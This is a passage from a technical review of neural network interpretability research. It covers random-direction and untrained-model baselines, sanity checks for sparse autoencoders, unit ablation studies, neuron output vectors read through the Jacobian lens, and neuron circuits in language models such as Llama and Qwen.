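| Random weights | The trained network, with an untrained one | The pattern depends on what the network learned, not only on the data, the architecture or the method of analysis |

Random examples are the easiest baseline to beat. BERT's neurons scored well above them, but so did random directions. A unit can also score higher than random directions for reasons unrelated to training. For example, a latent that fires only on the word "papers" is much easier to describe than a random direction, but an SAE can find such latents in an untrained network too.

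### Random directions and rotated layers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the comparison with random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Using a network that recognises handwritten digits and AlexNet, they ranked images by the activation of a single unit, then by a random mixture of the layer's units, and compared the top images from each ranking. The two sets seemed equally coherent, so they concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures. They judged the images by eye, without a score or blind raters.

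Bau and colleagues tested this conclusion with Network Dissection, which counts how many labelled concepts a layer's units match. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and rotated the layer's activations f(x):

r = Q f(x)

Q is a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix, so each number in r is a mixture of all 256 units. The rotation loses no information, because if the next layer first multiplies r by the reverse rotation, the network behaves exactly as before. Any change in the score therefore comes only from the choice of axes.

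The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If meaningful concepts lay along most directions, it would have matched about as many concepts, though different ones. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer part of the way, using fractional powers of Q, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased.

The two results are compatible because the tests use different criteria. A direction passes the first test if a viewer can see any similarity among the few images that activate it most. It passes the second if the 0.5% of positions where its activation is highest overlap enough with one concept from a fixed list.

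Suppose all 256 units vary equally and independently, with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them activates at 10 on buses. In a random mixture, a typical weight has a size of 1/16, so a bus raises the mixture's activation by only about 0.6. The mixture's top 0.5% of activations begin about 2.6 standard deviations above its average, so they cover roughly 2.6% of the area of buses, compared with 0.5% elsewhere. The mixture is therefore useless as a bus detector, but its top nine images could still look alike because many of the same units happen to be active together in them.

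The rotation test shows that AlexNet's axes align with Broden concepts better than random directions do. But the score counts distinct concepts, so it would also fall if many rotated units matched the same one. The test also compares the axes only with random directions, and learned directions can still do better than units, as the dictionary patterns did with human judges in ResNet-50.

### Trained and untrained language models

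Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used random weights as the baseline. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at its starting weights, before any training;
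- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

A language model described 100 random latents from each SAE, and the descriptions were scored by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest models, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

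The latents differed in what they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using its entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token t. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In randomised models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. Latents in the randomised models typically fired on one or a few tokens, such as "trainers", "tasks" or "Stark".

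These latents are scored correctly. A random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word, and "the word 'trainers'" is an accurate description of it. By most definitions the latent is monosemantic, but a good description doesn't show that the network learned what is described.

High entropy isn't enough either, because the control had the highest entropy and its latents were meaningless. Informative latents have both high entropy and a good description, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model these appeared mainly in the trained version. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with randomised models and measuring how abstract latents are. They consider entropy only a rough measure of abstractness, since a latent for many spellings of one word could score higher than a latent for an idea that one word usually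 expresses.

The result may also depend on the input being language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. Words are already sparse and meaningful in the input, whereas a chess concept such as a fork need not appear there as a rare event.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The untrained models still had fully trained autoencoders. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, keeping the language model and randomising parts of the SAE. An SAE has an *encoder*, the weights that determine when each latent fires, and a *decoder*, the directions that the latents add up to rebuild the activations. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions:

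- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random and never change.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder weights are random and never change, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

An experiment on artificial data gave reason to doubt the usual scores. The dataset had 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE tested reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones.

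The main experiments used the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 were active per token. The table shows the results for one type of SAE, with the better random starting point for each frozen version:

| Version | Variation reproduced | Concept detection, best latent | Concept detection, best five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
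| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Random guessing scores 0.5 in the detection columns. The editing test swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", then averages two scores: how often the model's output places Paris in Japan, and how often it is still correct on other facts about Paris.

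Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results as 0.69 for the baselines against 0.72 for the trained SAE on detection, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder's editing score of 0.55 is weak because an edit that changed nothing would average 0.5, scoring 0 on the first half of the test and 1 on the second.

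In a later layer of the same model, though, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51 on editing, and every frozen version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In that layer, the test couldn't distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, or probably from no edit at all, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' complaint about the metrics.

The fully trained and soft-frozen SAEs scored most similarly on automated descriptions. When a judge used descriptions of 200 latents per SAE to sort activating passages from random ones, the average scores were 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. A cosine similarity limit of 0.8 still leaves a lot of room for learning, since up to 36% of a direction's squared length can be new. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves only about 10%, the detection and editing scores fell just slightly, to 0.64 and 0.68.

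A better objection is that the encoder was free to learn in both decoder baselines. The encoder determines when a latent fires, which is all the judge is shown. When the encoder was frozen, making the firing patterns random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. So random decoder directions barely affect the quality of descriptions, but random encoder directions affect it a great deal. The experiment is good evidence that a well-described latent need not have a meaningful decoder direction, which matters to anyone who steers a model by adding that direction. It is much weaker evidence that any latent would get a good description.

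Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. Huang and colleagues cite it as one of several warnings that accurate reconstruction can make latents look better than they are.

### Neurons in a current language model

Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either one *mode* (a group of similar computations) or one that matters overwhelmingly more than the others. They also analyze random directions as a baseline. This is the right kind of control because their method traces which components drive a neuron and use its output, then clusters the results, and clustering could produce a small number of modes for almost any direction. The claim that neurons are interpretable, natural units of computation therefore depends on how much more cleanly they divide into modes than random directions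 do, not on the number of modes alone.

Their 95% detection accuracy is measured only against random text, the weakest of the three baselines. By itself, it doesn't show that neurons are easier to describe than other directions, or that a neuron in an untrained copy of the model would do worse. A network with random weights would be an interesting test because its activation functions distinguish the neuron axes from other directions even before training.

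The baselines also need testing on unusual text, such as the kinds testingthewaters lists, because neurons might score higher than random directions on ordinary text but not on jailbreaks or nonsense.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison first requires the latent and the random direction to fire equally often. Without a threshold, a random direction whose values are centred on zero is positive on roughly half of all tokens. Almost every 32-token passage then contains an activating token, so a judge can't separate activating passages from the rest. A latent that fires on one token in 1,000 is active in only about 3% of passages, if its firings are independent. The random direction should therefore have a threshold that it also exceeds on one token in 1,000. Otherwise, the latent may score higher only because it fires less often.

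The baseline also depends on how the random directions are chosen. Korznikov and colleagues drew some directions uniformly and others to match how the model's activations vary. With a frozen decoder, the matched directions reproduced 57% of the variation and the uniform ones 43%. With a frozen encoder, the matched directions reproduced 11% and the uniform ones 48%. Since either choice can be the stronger baseline, a study should report both.

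Scores for the units and for the baseline should come from the same probe dataset, with examples from the same parts of the activation range. The number of candidates searched should also match. Someone who searches 73,728 latents for the best detector of French should search 73,728 random directions too, because a search that large will find some matches by luck. Luck also matters when judging units one at a time. If the cutoff is a score that 5% of random directions reach, about 500 of 10,000 units would pass even if the units were no more interpretable than random directions.

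Judges should not know which examples come from baselines, and giving units and baselines equal firing rates helps to hide this. When the judge is a language model, the same model should write the descriptions for both units and baselines, with the same prompt and number of attempts. If agents spend hours refining a neuron's description, they should spend as long on the description of a random direction.

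## Whether selective units matter when they are removed

A unit can score far above random directions and still contribute nothing to the network's output. Researchers test a unit's contribution by *ablation*, which means fixing its activation at a value that doesn't depend on the current input, running the network again and measuring how much worse it performs.

### Ways to remove a unit

The main versions of ablation differ in what they remove and what they put in its place:

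- *Zero ablation* sets the unit's activation to 0 on every input.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the unit's average over a dataset.
- *Resample ablation* copies in the unit's activation on some other input.
- *Directional ablation* removes a mixture of units. If x is the list of a layer's activations and d is a direction of length 1, it replaces x with x − (x · d)d.

Researchers can also remove many units together, or one after another until accuracy collapses.

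A selective unit may be unused. Suppose an image classifier gives "tiger" a score of 2a₁ + 2a₂ + 0a₃, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the outputs of three units, and gives every other class a score of 1. All three units output 1 on tigers and 0 on everything else, so they are perfectly selective. Removing a₃ changes nothing because its weight is zero. Removing only a₁ or only a₂ lowers the tiger score from 4 to 2, which is still the highest score. Removing both makes the network miss every tiger. Someone who removed one unit at a time and looked only at accuracy would conclude that none of the three mattered.

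### Effects on overall performance

Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's class selectivity index with the rise in test loss after zero ablation. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selective units were barely more important than others. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so selective units were less important. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Selective units were also no more important than others in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

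They also found that networks that generalise better rely less on any particular unit. They reasoned that a network that memorises its training images uses more of its capacity than one that learns general patterns, so removing a random unit is more likely to destroy something the network uses. They tested this by shuffling some training labels, which forces a network to memorise. As they removed more units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels.

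The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

Because these experiments removed units in random order, they show that good networks spread their computation across many units, but not that bad networks depend on selective ones. Batch normalization links the two findings, since it made networks more robust to ablation and also lowered their units' selectivity. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may be harmful and that studying them may mislead researchers. They add that they measured selectivity only for classes, so the result may not extend to units selective for features such as fur or wheels.

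### Effects on particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit test and measured accuracy on each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses reduce overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

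Many other units behaved like the bed unit. Removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units whose removal most damaged a chosen class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

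Some of the largest drops may be due to chance, because each class has only 200 test images and the largest of 365 changes will usually look large. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions in the same layer. The worst-affected class lost more accuracy when they removed units than when they removed random directions, so chance alone doesn't explain the drops.

Removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it reduced accuracy more on the class it affected most. Selectivity only roughly predicts which class that is. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the most affected class from a unit's selectivity for every class, and it was right for 38% of units in networks it hadn't seen.

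Bau and colleagues asked how few units a class depends on. For each class, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier by how much removing each one damaged that class on training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images, which avoids counting lucky drops. The four most important units for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows what happened with larger groups:

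| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 points.

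Bau and colleagues chose these units for their importance, so the experiment doesn't directly show that *selective* units matter. But they found that units important to many classes matched labelled concepts better than units important to one class or none. A unit important to many classes, such as one that detects trees in many kinds of scene, can have a modest class selectivity index.

The result was similar in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%, and the network drew the walls and windows that the trees would have hidden.

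These studies seem to disagree mostly because they use different measures. Morcos et al. and Zhou et al. agree that selective units matter little for overall accuracy, but Zhou et al.'s results show why that average hides specialised units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise describes units that matter for most classes, which an overall average will always favour, units that matter for a few, and units that don't matter at all.

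Two other differences probably contribute. The convolutional networks that Morcos and colleagues used for the selectivity test had batch normalization, which Zhou and colleagues found makes single units less important to particular classes. Much of the evidence for specialised units also comes from the last convolutional layer, while the negative correlation in CIFAR-10 came from early layers.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

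Ablation can show whether a finished network uses its selective units, but not whether it had to learn them. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos addressed this second question by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = classification error − α × (average class selectivity)

They average the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that large layers don't dominate. They leave out the output layer, since its units have to be selective. Training minimises the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up.

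Networks could lose much of their selectivity at little or no cost:

| Network and images | Reduction in selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

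ResNet-18 reached its best accuracy, 53.60%, at α = −1, compared with 51.57% for ordinary training. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

A network could keep its selectivity but move it from single units to combinations of units, where the index wouldn't detect it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed.

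Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their experiment supports this, but it shows only that a network *can* work without selective units. A normally trained network may still depend on those it has, as the ski resort result suggests. The experiment also doesn't show whether the low-selectivity networks lost units that respond to features such as wheels or fur.

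*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) reports a similar result in language models. Inhibiting monosemantic neurons in pre-trained Pythia models improved performance, most of all when done in the middle layers.

### A trade-off in robustness

Networks with lower selectivity do worse when someone deliberately tries to fool them. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks with different values of α and tested them on two kinds of altered image.

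On images with ordinary corruptions, such as those a poor camera might produce, ResNet-18's average accuracy rose from 13.5% with normal training to 17% when training reduced selectivity (α = −2), and it improved on all 15 types of corruption. But networks with low selectivity did worse on images with small changes calculated from the network's own gradients to cause mistakes.

Training for robustness also changed selectivity. Training on heavily altered images, which is known to improve robustness, lowered selectivity, whereas training on adversarial images raised it. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that spreading information over many units reduces the effect of random damage but gives an attacker more units to exploit. Consistent with this, they found that changes to the input affected more dimensions of the early layers in low-selectivity networks. However, they tested only image classifiers,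 and even the improved accuracy on corrupted images was very low.

### Selectivity early in training

If networks don't need selective units, it is strange that they learn so many. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) investigated why by studying ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data (or *epoch*). It fell again over the next three to five epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

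They removed units at different points in training, either in order of selectivity or at random. In most of the early and middle layers, removing selective units did more damage early in training than later, but even then it did less damage than removing random units. In the last group of layers, removing selective units always did more damage than removing random ones.

They then used Leavitt and Morcos's training term with α = −20 on the early and middle layers. Applying it from the beginning of training clearly reduced accuracy, but introducing it after one to five epochs made little difference to accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in a finished network's early layers are left over from a stage when they were useful. They speculate that an almost untrained network behaves much like a linear function, so its later layers can use class information from early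 ones as a crude shortcut.

The timing result is convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Increasing selectivity during the first epochs also reduced accuracy, so any strong interference at that stage may be harmful. The damage wasn't permanent, because a network recovered by epoch 20 if the penalty ended after four epochs.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, use this debate to argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition. A striking picture of what activates a neuron encourages people to assume that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron has a distinct job, and that it is typical of the network. Researchers often don't test any of these assumptions. To show how to do better, they rewrite one claim in four versions:

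| Version | Claim | Weakness or strength |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to contradict |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | They could exist without mattering |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | Names an experiment and a result that would refute the claim |
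| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity | Also predicts where the damage will occur and how large it will be |

The strong version includes the rival hypothesis that the network relies on selectivity spread across neurons. If so, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single curve neurons.

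By this standard, Morcos and colleagues tested the average claim. Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing the strong claim because they looked at where the damage occurred, but their comparison used random directions instead of directions for a particular concept. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that intervention-based work meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard better than other interpretability work, but that its hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

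### Selective neurons in language models

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studies neurons in language models that respond differently to the meanings of an ambiguous word. In GPT-2, mean-ablating the neurons for one meaning raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 0.55 on sentences that used that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences that used the other. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing such neurons changed predictions three to five times as much as removing the same number of other neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The absolute effects were small in all the models.

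Neurons that researchers choose for their importance have larger effects, as in the ski resort experiment. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the neurons most important to some language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. After the removal, the six models tested made grammatical mistakes but could still largely reason.

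Overall averages are also a problem in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which removes neurons selective for grammatical roles, such as the person performing an action. One role makes up 55.8% of the test examples and another 5.6%, so the paper warns that the overall score may not reflect damage to a particular role.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They measured the change in predictions by the KL divergence:

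D = Σ p log(p/q)

p is the probability of each possible next token before ablation, and q is its probability after ablation. D is 0 if the probabilities don't change. Ablating all six neurons gave a median D of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually gave a value near 0.

To see how the six work together, the researchers removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and tried every combination of the group:

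| Neurons kept from the group | Average D |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest one | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The group is clearly necessary, but no single neuron in it is. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised D from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What ablation can miss

The "an" group shows the most common problem with ablation, which is that removing one unit has little effect when others do the same job. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a readable unit whose removal barely changed the model's predictions because many other units carried the same feature. The paper recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once. This requires knowing the direction, and removing an inaccurate one may remove other features too.

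Later parts of a network can also partly offset a missing signal, an effect called *self-repair*. Suppose a unit normally contributes 5 to some output, and a later component cancels 60% of any change in that contribution. Zero ablation will then lower the output by only 2, so the unit will look less than half as important as it is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such a component always responds in proportion to the change, rather than switching on in response to damage. On this view, zero, mean and resample ablation are the same intervention at different strengths, so their results can differ even when the unit's role is the same.

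The effects of removing neurons can also cancel out within a group. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compares the joint effect of removing 100 neurons at once with the sum of their separate effects. Across 50 groups, the sum was always negative, but the joint effect was positive in 90% of cases. The ranking of single neurons by importance was also unreliable. Rankings calculated on two halves of the data had a rank correlation of 0.059 in one setting and −0.366 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A list of a language model's most important neurons, made by removing them one at a time, may therefore be mostly noise.

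Finally, the replacement value can itself cause damage. If a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to 0 gives later layers a value that never occurred in training, and the resulting errors may be unrelated to the information the unit carries. Replacing the activation with its mean, 10, is much safer.

For a unit that rarely fires, zero ablation can be a smaller change than mean ablation. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on 1% of images and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.1. Zero ablation changes the unit's output only on the images where it fires. Mean ablation changes it on every image, and the average change is about twice as large. This may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found that zero ablation did less damage than mean ablation in their CIFAR-10 networks. Resample ablation always uses a value that the unit takes on some input, but that value may not fit with the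 rest of the layer's activations on the current input.

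## What a unit adds to the network's output

Ablation can show that a unit matters without showing what it contributes. For an MLP neuron in a transformer, the contribution is easy to isolate. On every token, each neuron multiplies its activation a by its own output vector w and adds the result to the residual stream r:

r ← r + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Training fixes the vectors, so only the activations depend on the text. Shone and Dunlap therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. A neuron adds its vector automatically in certain contexts, even if those contexts have nothing in common.

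### What each pole adds

The activation of a gated neuron is Swish(g) × h, so when the gate g is open, the activation has the same sign as h. A positive activation adds a positive multiple of w, and a negative one adds a positive multiple of −w.

The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's vector, u. Ignoring a final normalization step, a last-layer neuron with activation a and output vector w changes the token's score by a(w · u). Suppose w · u is −0.5 for "John" and 0.3 for "London". An activation of −6 raises the score of "John" by 3 and lowers that of "London" by 1.8, and an activation of +6 does the reverse.

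The two poles always push the same words in opposite directions, but they needn't have opposite meanings. If a vector raises first names most and lowers French verbs most, the neuron promotes first names at one pole and French verbs at the other. The gate may also leave one pole almost unused. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w and promotes the words that w lowers, not the ones w raises.

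### Reading a vector as words

Multiplying w by u isn't enough for neurons in earlier layers, because later layers transform what the neuron adds before it reaches the output. Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the *Jacobian lens* (J-lens). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this lens to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

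Elie, in *J-space, open models*, an informal set of experiments written largely by an AI model, gives a plain account of how it works. One nudges the residual stream at some layer while the model reads text and records how the final layer moves in response. The average response over many positions and prompts is a matrix, J, the layer's typical influence on the output. The score of a token for a vector w is then

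score = u · norm(Jw)

where norm is the model's final normalization step.

For example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, the neuron's output vector w is (1, 0), and the vector for "boat" is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so the neuron appears to have no effect on the score for "boat". But if later layers typically add twice the first number to the second, Jw is (1, 2), and the score for "boat" is 2 before normalization.

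Averaging is also the lens's weakness. A neuron may fire in only a few contexts, and later layers may process its output differently there than in ordinary text. If its output promotes "boat" in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, the average shows no effect.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions also give very noisy measurements, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each and combines the matrices with learned weights. These weights mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. An incoherent reading of a neuron may therefore come from a flaw in the lens.

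### Unrelated inputs, one contribution

Shone and Dunlap used this output-side view to revisit three objections to interpreting neurons and tested their answers by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

The first objection is that a single neuron fires on unrelated inputs. This does happen, as with John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, but a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. That doesn't mean 99% of neurons are monosemantic, because the percentage is a share of cases, not of neurons. A neuron that promotes first names at one pole and French verbs at the other also wouldn't necessarily raise the percentage, since it never promotes both at once.

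The second objection is that a model's representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, so the same vector might mean one thing in layer 5 and another in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. That would make a list of neurons' contributions much easier to use, because one could directly compare neurons from different layers.

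Facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which is consistent with the redundancy that ablation studies repeatedly find. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

A companion study tested practical uses for neurons. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the network's output. Used as steering vectors, the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, neurons beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

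One would expect this pattern if neurons were cleaner on the output side than on the input side. It isn't strong evidence for that, because the two tasks use different baselines and a trained classifier may be harder to beat than a trained steering vector. But the steering result does show that the output vectors affect behaviour, which a plausible list of words from a lens can't establish.

### Grouping firings by their circuits

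A unit that always adds the same vector can still play different roles, because later layers can use that vector in different ways. Suppose a neuron adds (1, 1) to a two-dimensional residual stream. In a later layer, neuron A reads only the first number and neuron B reads only the second. If A's gate is open only in weather reports and B's only in travel guides, the same addition changes A's output in weather reports and B's output in travel guides.

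Tigges and colleagues clustered a neuron's firings by the earlier neurons that drove them and the later neurons that used the output. The firings in each cluster, called a mode, play a similar role in the network even if the texts look different.

Most neurons have a single mode or one dominant mode, and the rest have only a few. A neuron with one dominant mode still does more than one thing. The Colorado neuron, for example, also has a rare tornado mode. A mode is dominant because the others have little causal effect, on average, on the text tested. Those other modes could still have a large effect on an unusual prompt, which is where someone auditing a model would most want to know about them.

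Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important firings serve a small set of functions that a short description can capture. This claim is weaker than saying each neuron has one meaning, and much easier to defend.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The best-known figures come from Cammarata, who audited neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B and describes the results as preliminary:

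| Result | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

These percentages are shares of poles. If the audit covered both poles of every neuron, the share of whole neurons with one main job at each pole would be between 80% and 90%, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron fail.

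Cammarata says the figures can change with how far down the activation range one looks, how deep the neuron is in the network, how dense its circuits are, and what one counts as "one thing". Cammarata also examined smaller sets of neurons more closely, considering only strong activations, and found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

The first two rows of the table also add up to that 97%. Someone who regards two related jobs as one theme could report 97% from the same audit, someone who doesn't could report 90%, and a strict judge who counts the offshoots as separate jobs would report a lower figure. Cammarata says the number went back into the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

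Results were roughly similar across dense and mixture-of-experts models, including models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If this holds up, it matters more than the exact percentage, because a method that works only on small models would be of little use for overseeing the largest ones.

Cammarata's argument against superposition also depends on what happens downstream of a unit. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, so the feature was not stored there, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. The inputs to the dog neurons look the same on both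 accounts, so deciding between them requires examining the later neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons were the wrong units, one might expect any particular behaviour to involve a huge number of them. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs such as "The parents" (followed by "are") and "The parent" (followed by "is"). For each of four sentence types, they:

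1. measured the model's preference, m, for the right verb form over the wrong one;
2. estimated each neuron's effect on m by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of m;
3. kept the k neurons with the largest effects as the *circuit*, and set all the others to their average activations;
4. tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

They scored how much of the preference the circuit preserves:

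faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with nothing and 4.8 with only the circuit. Faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. A second score, *completeness*, applies the same formula to the model without the circuit, so it should be close to 0. If m falls to 1.2 without the circuit, completeness is 0.05.

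About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, which made circuits of neurons as small as circuits of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had usually represented neurons by the MLP block's *output*, but its coordinates aren't neurons, because the output is the sum of all the neurons' contributions to the residual stream. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with SAE latents by taking the gradients in step 2 from a simplified copy of the model, with its nonlinear steps replaced by linear approximations. They still tested the circuits on the original model.

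They also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons handled particular steps, and changing their activations changed the answer.

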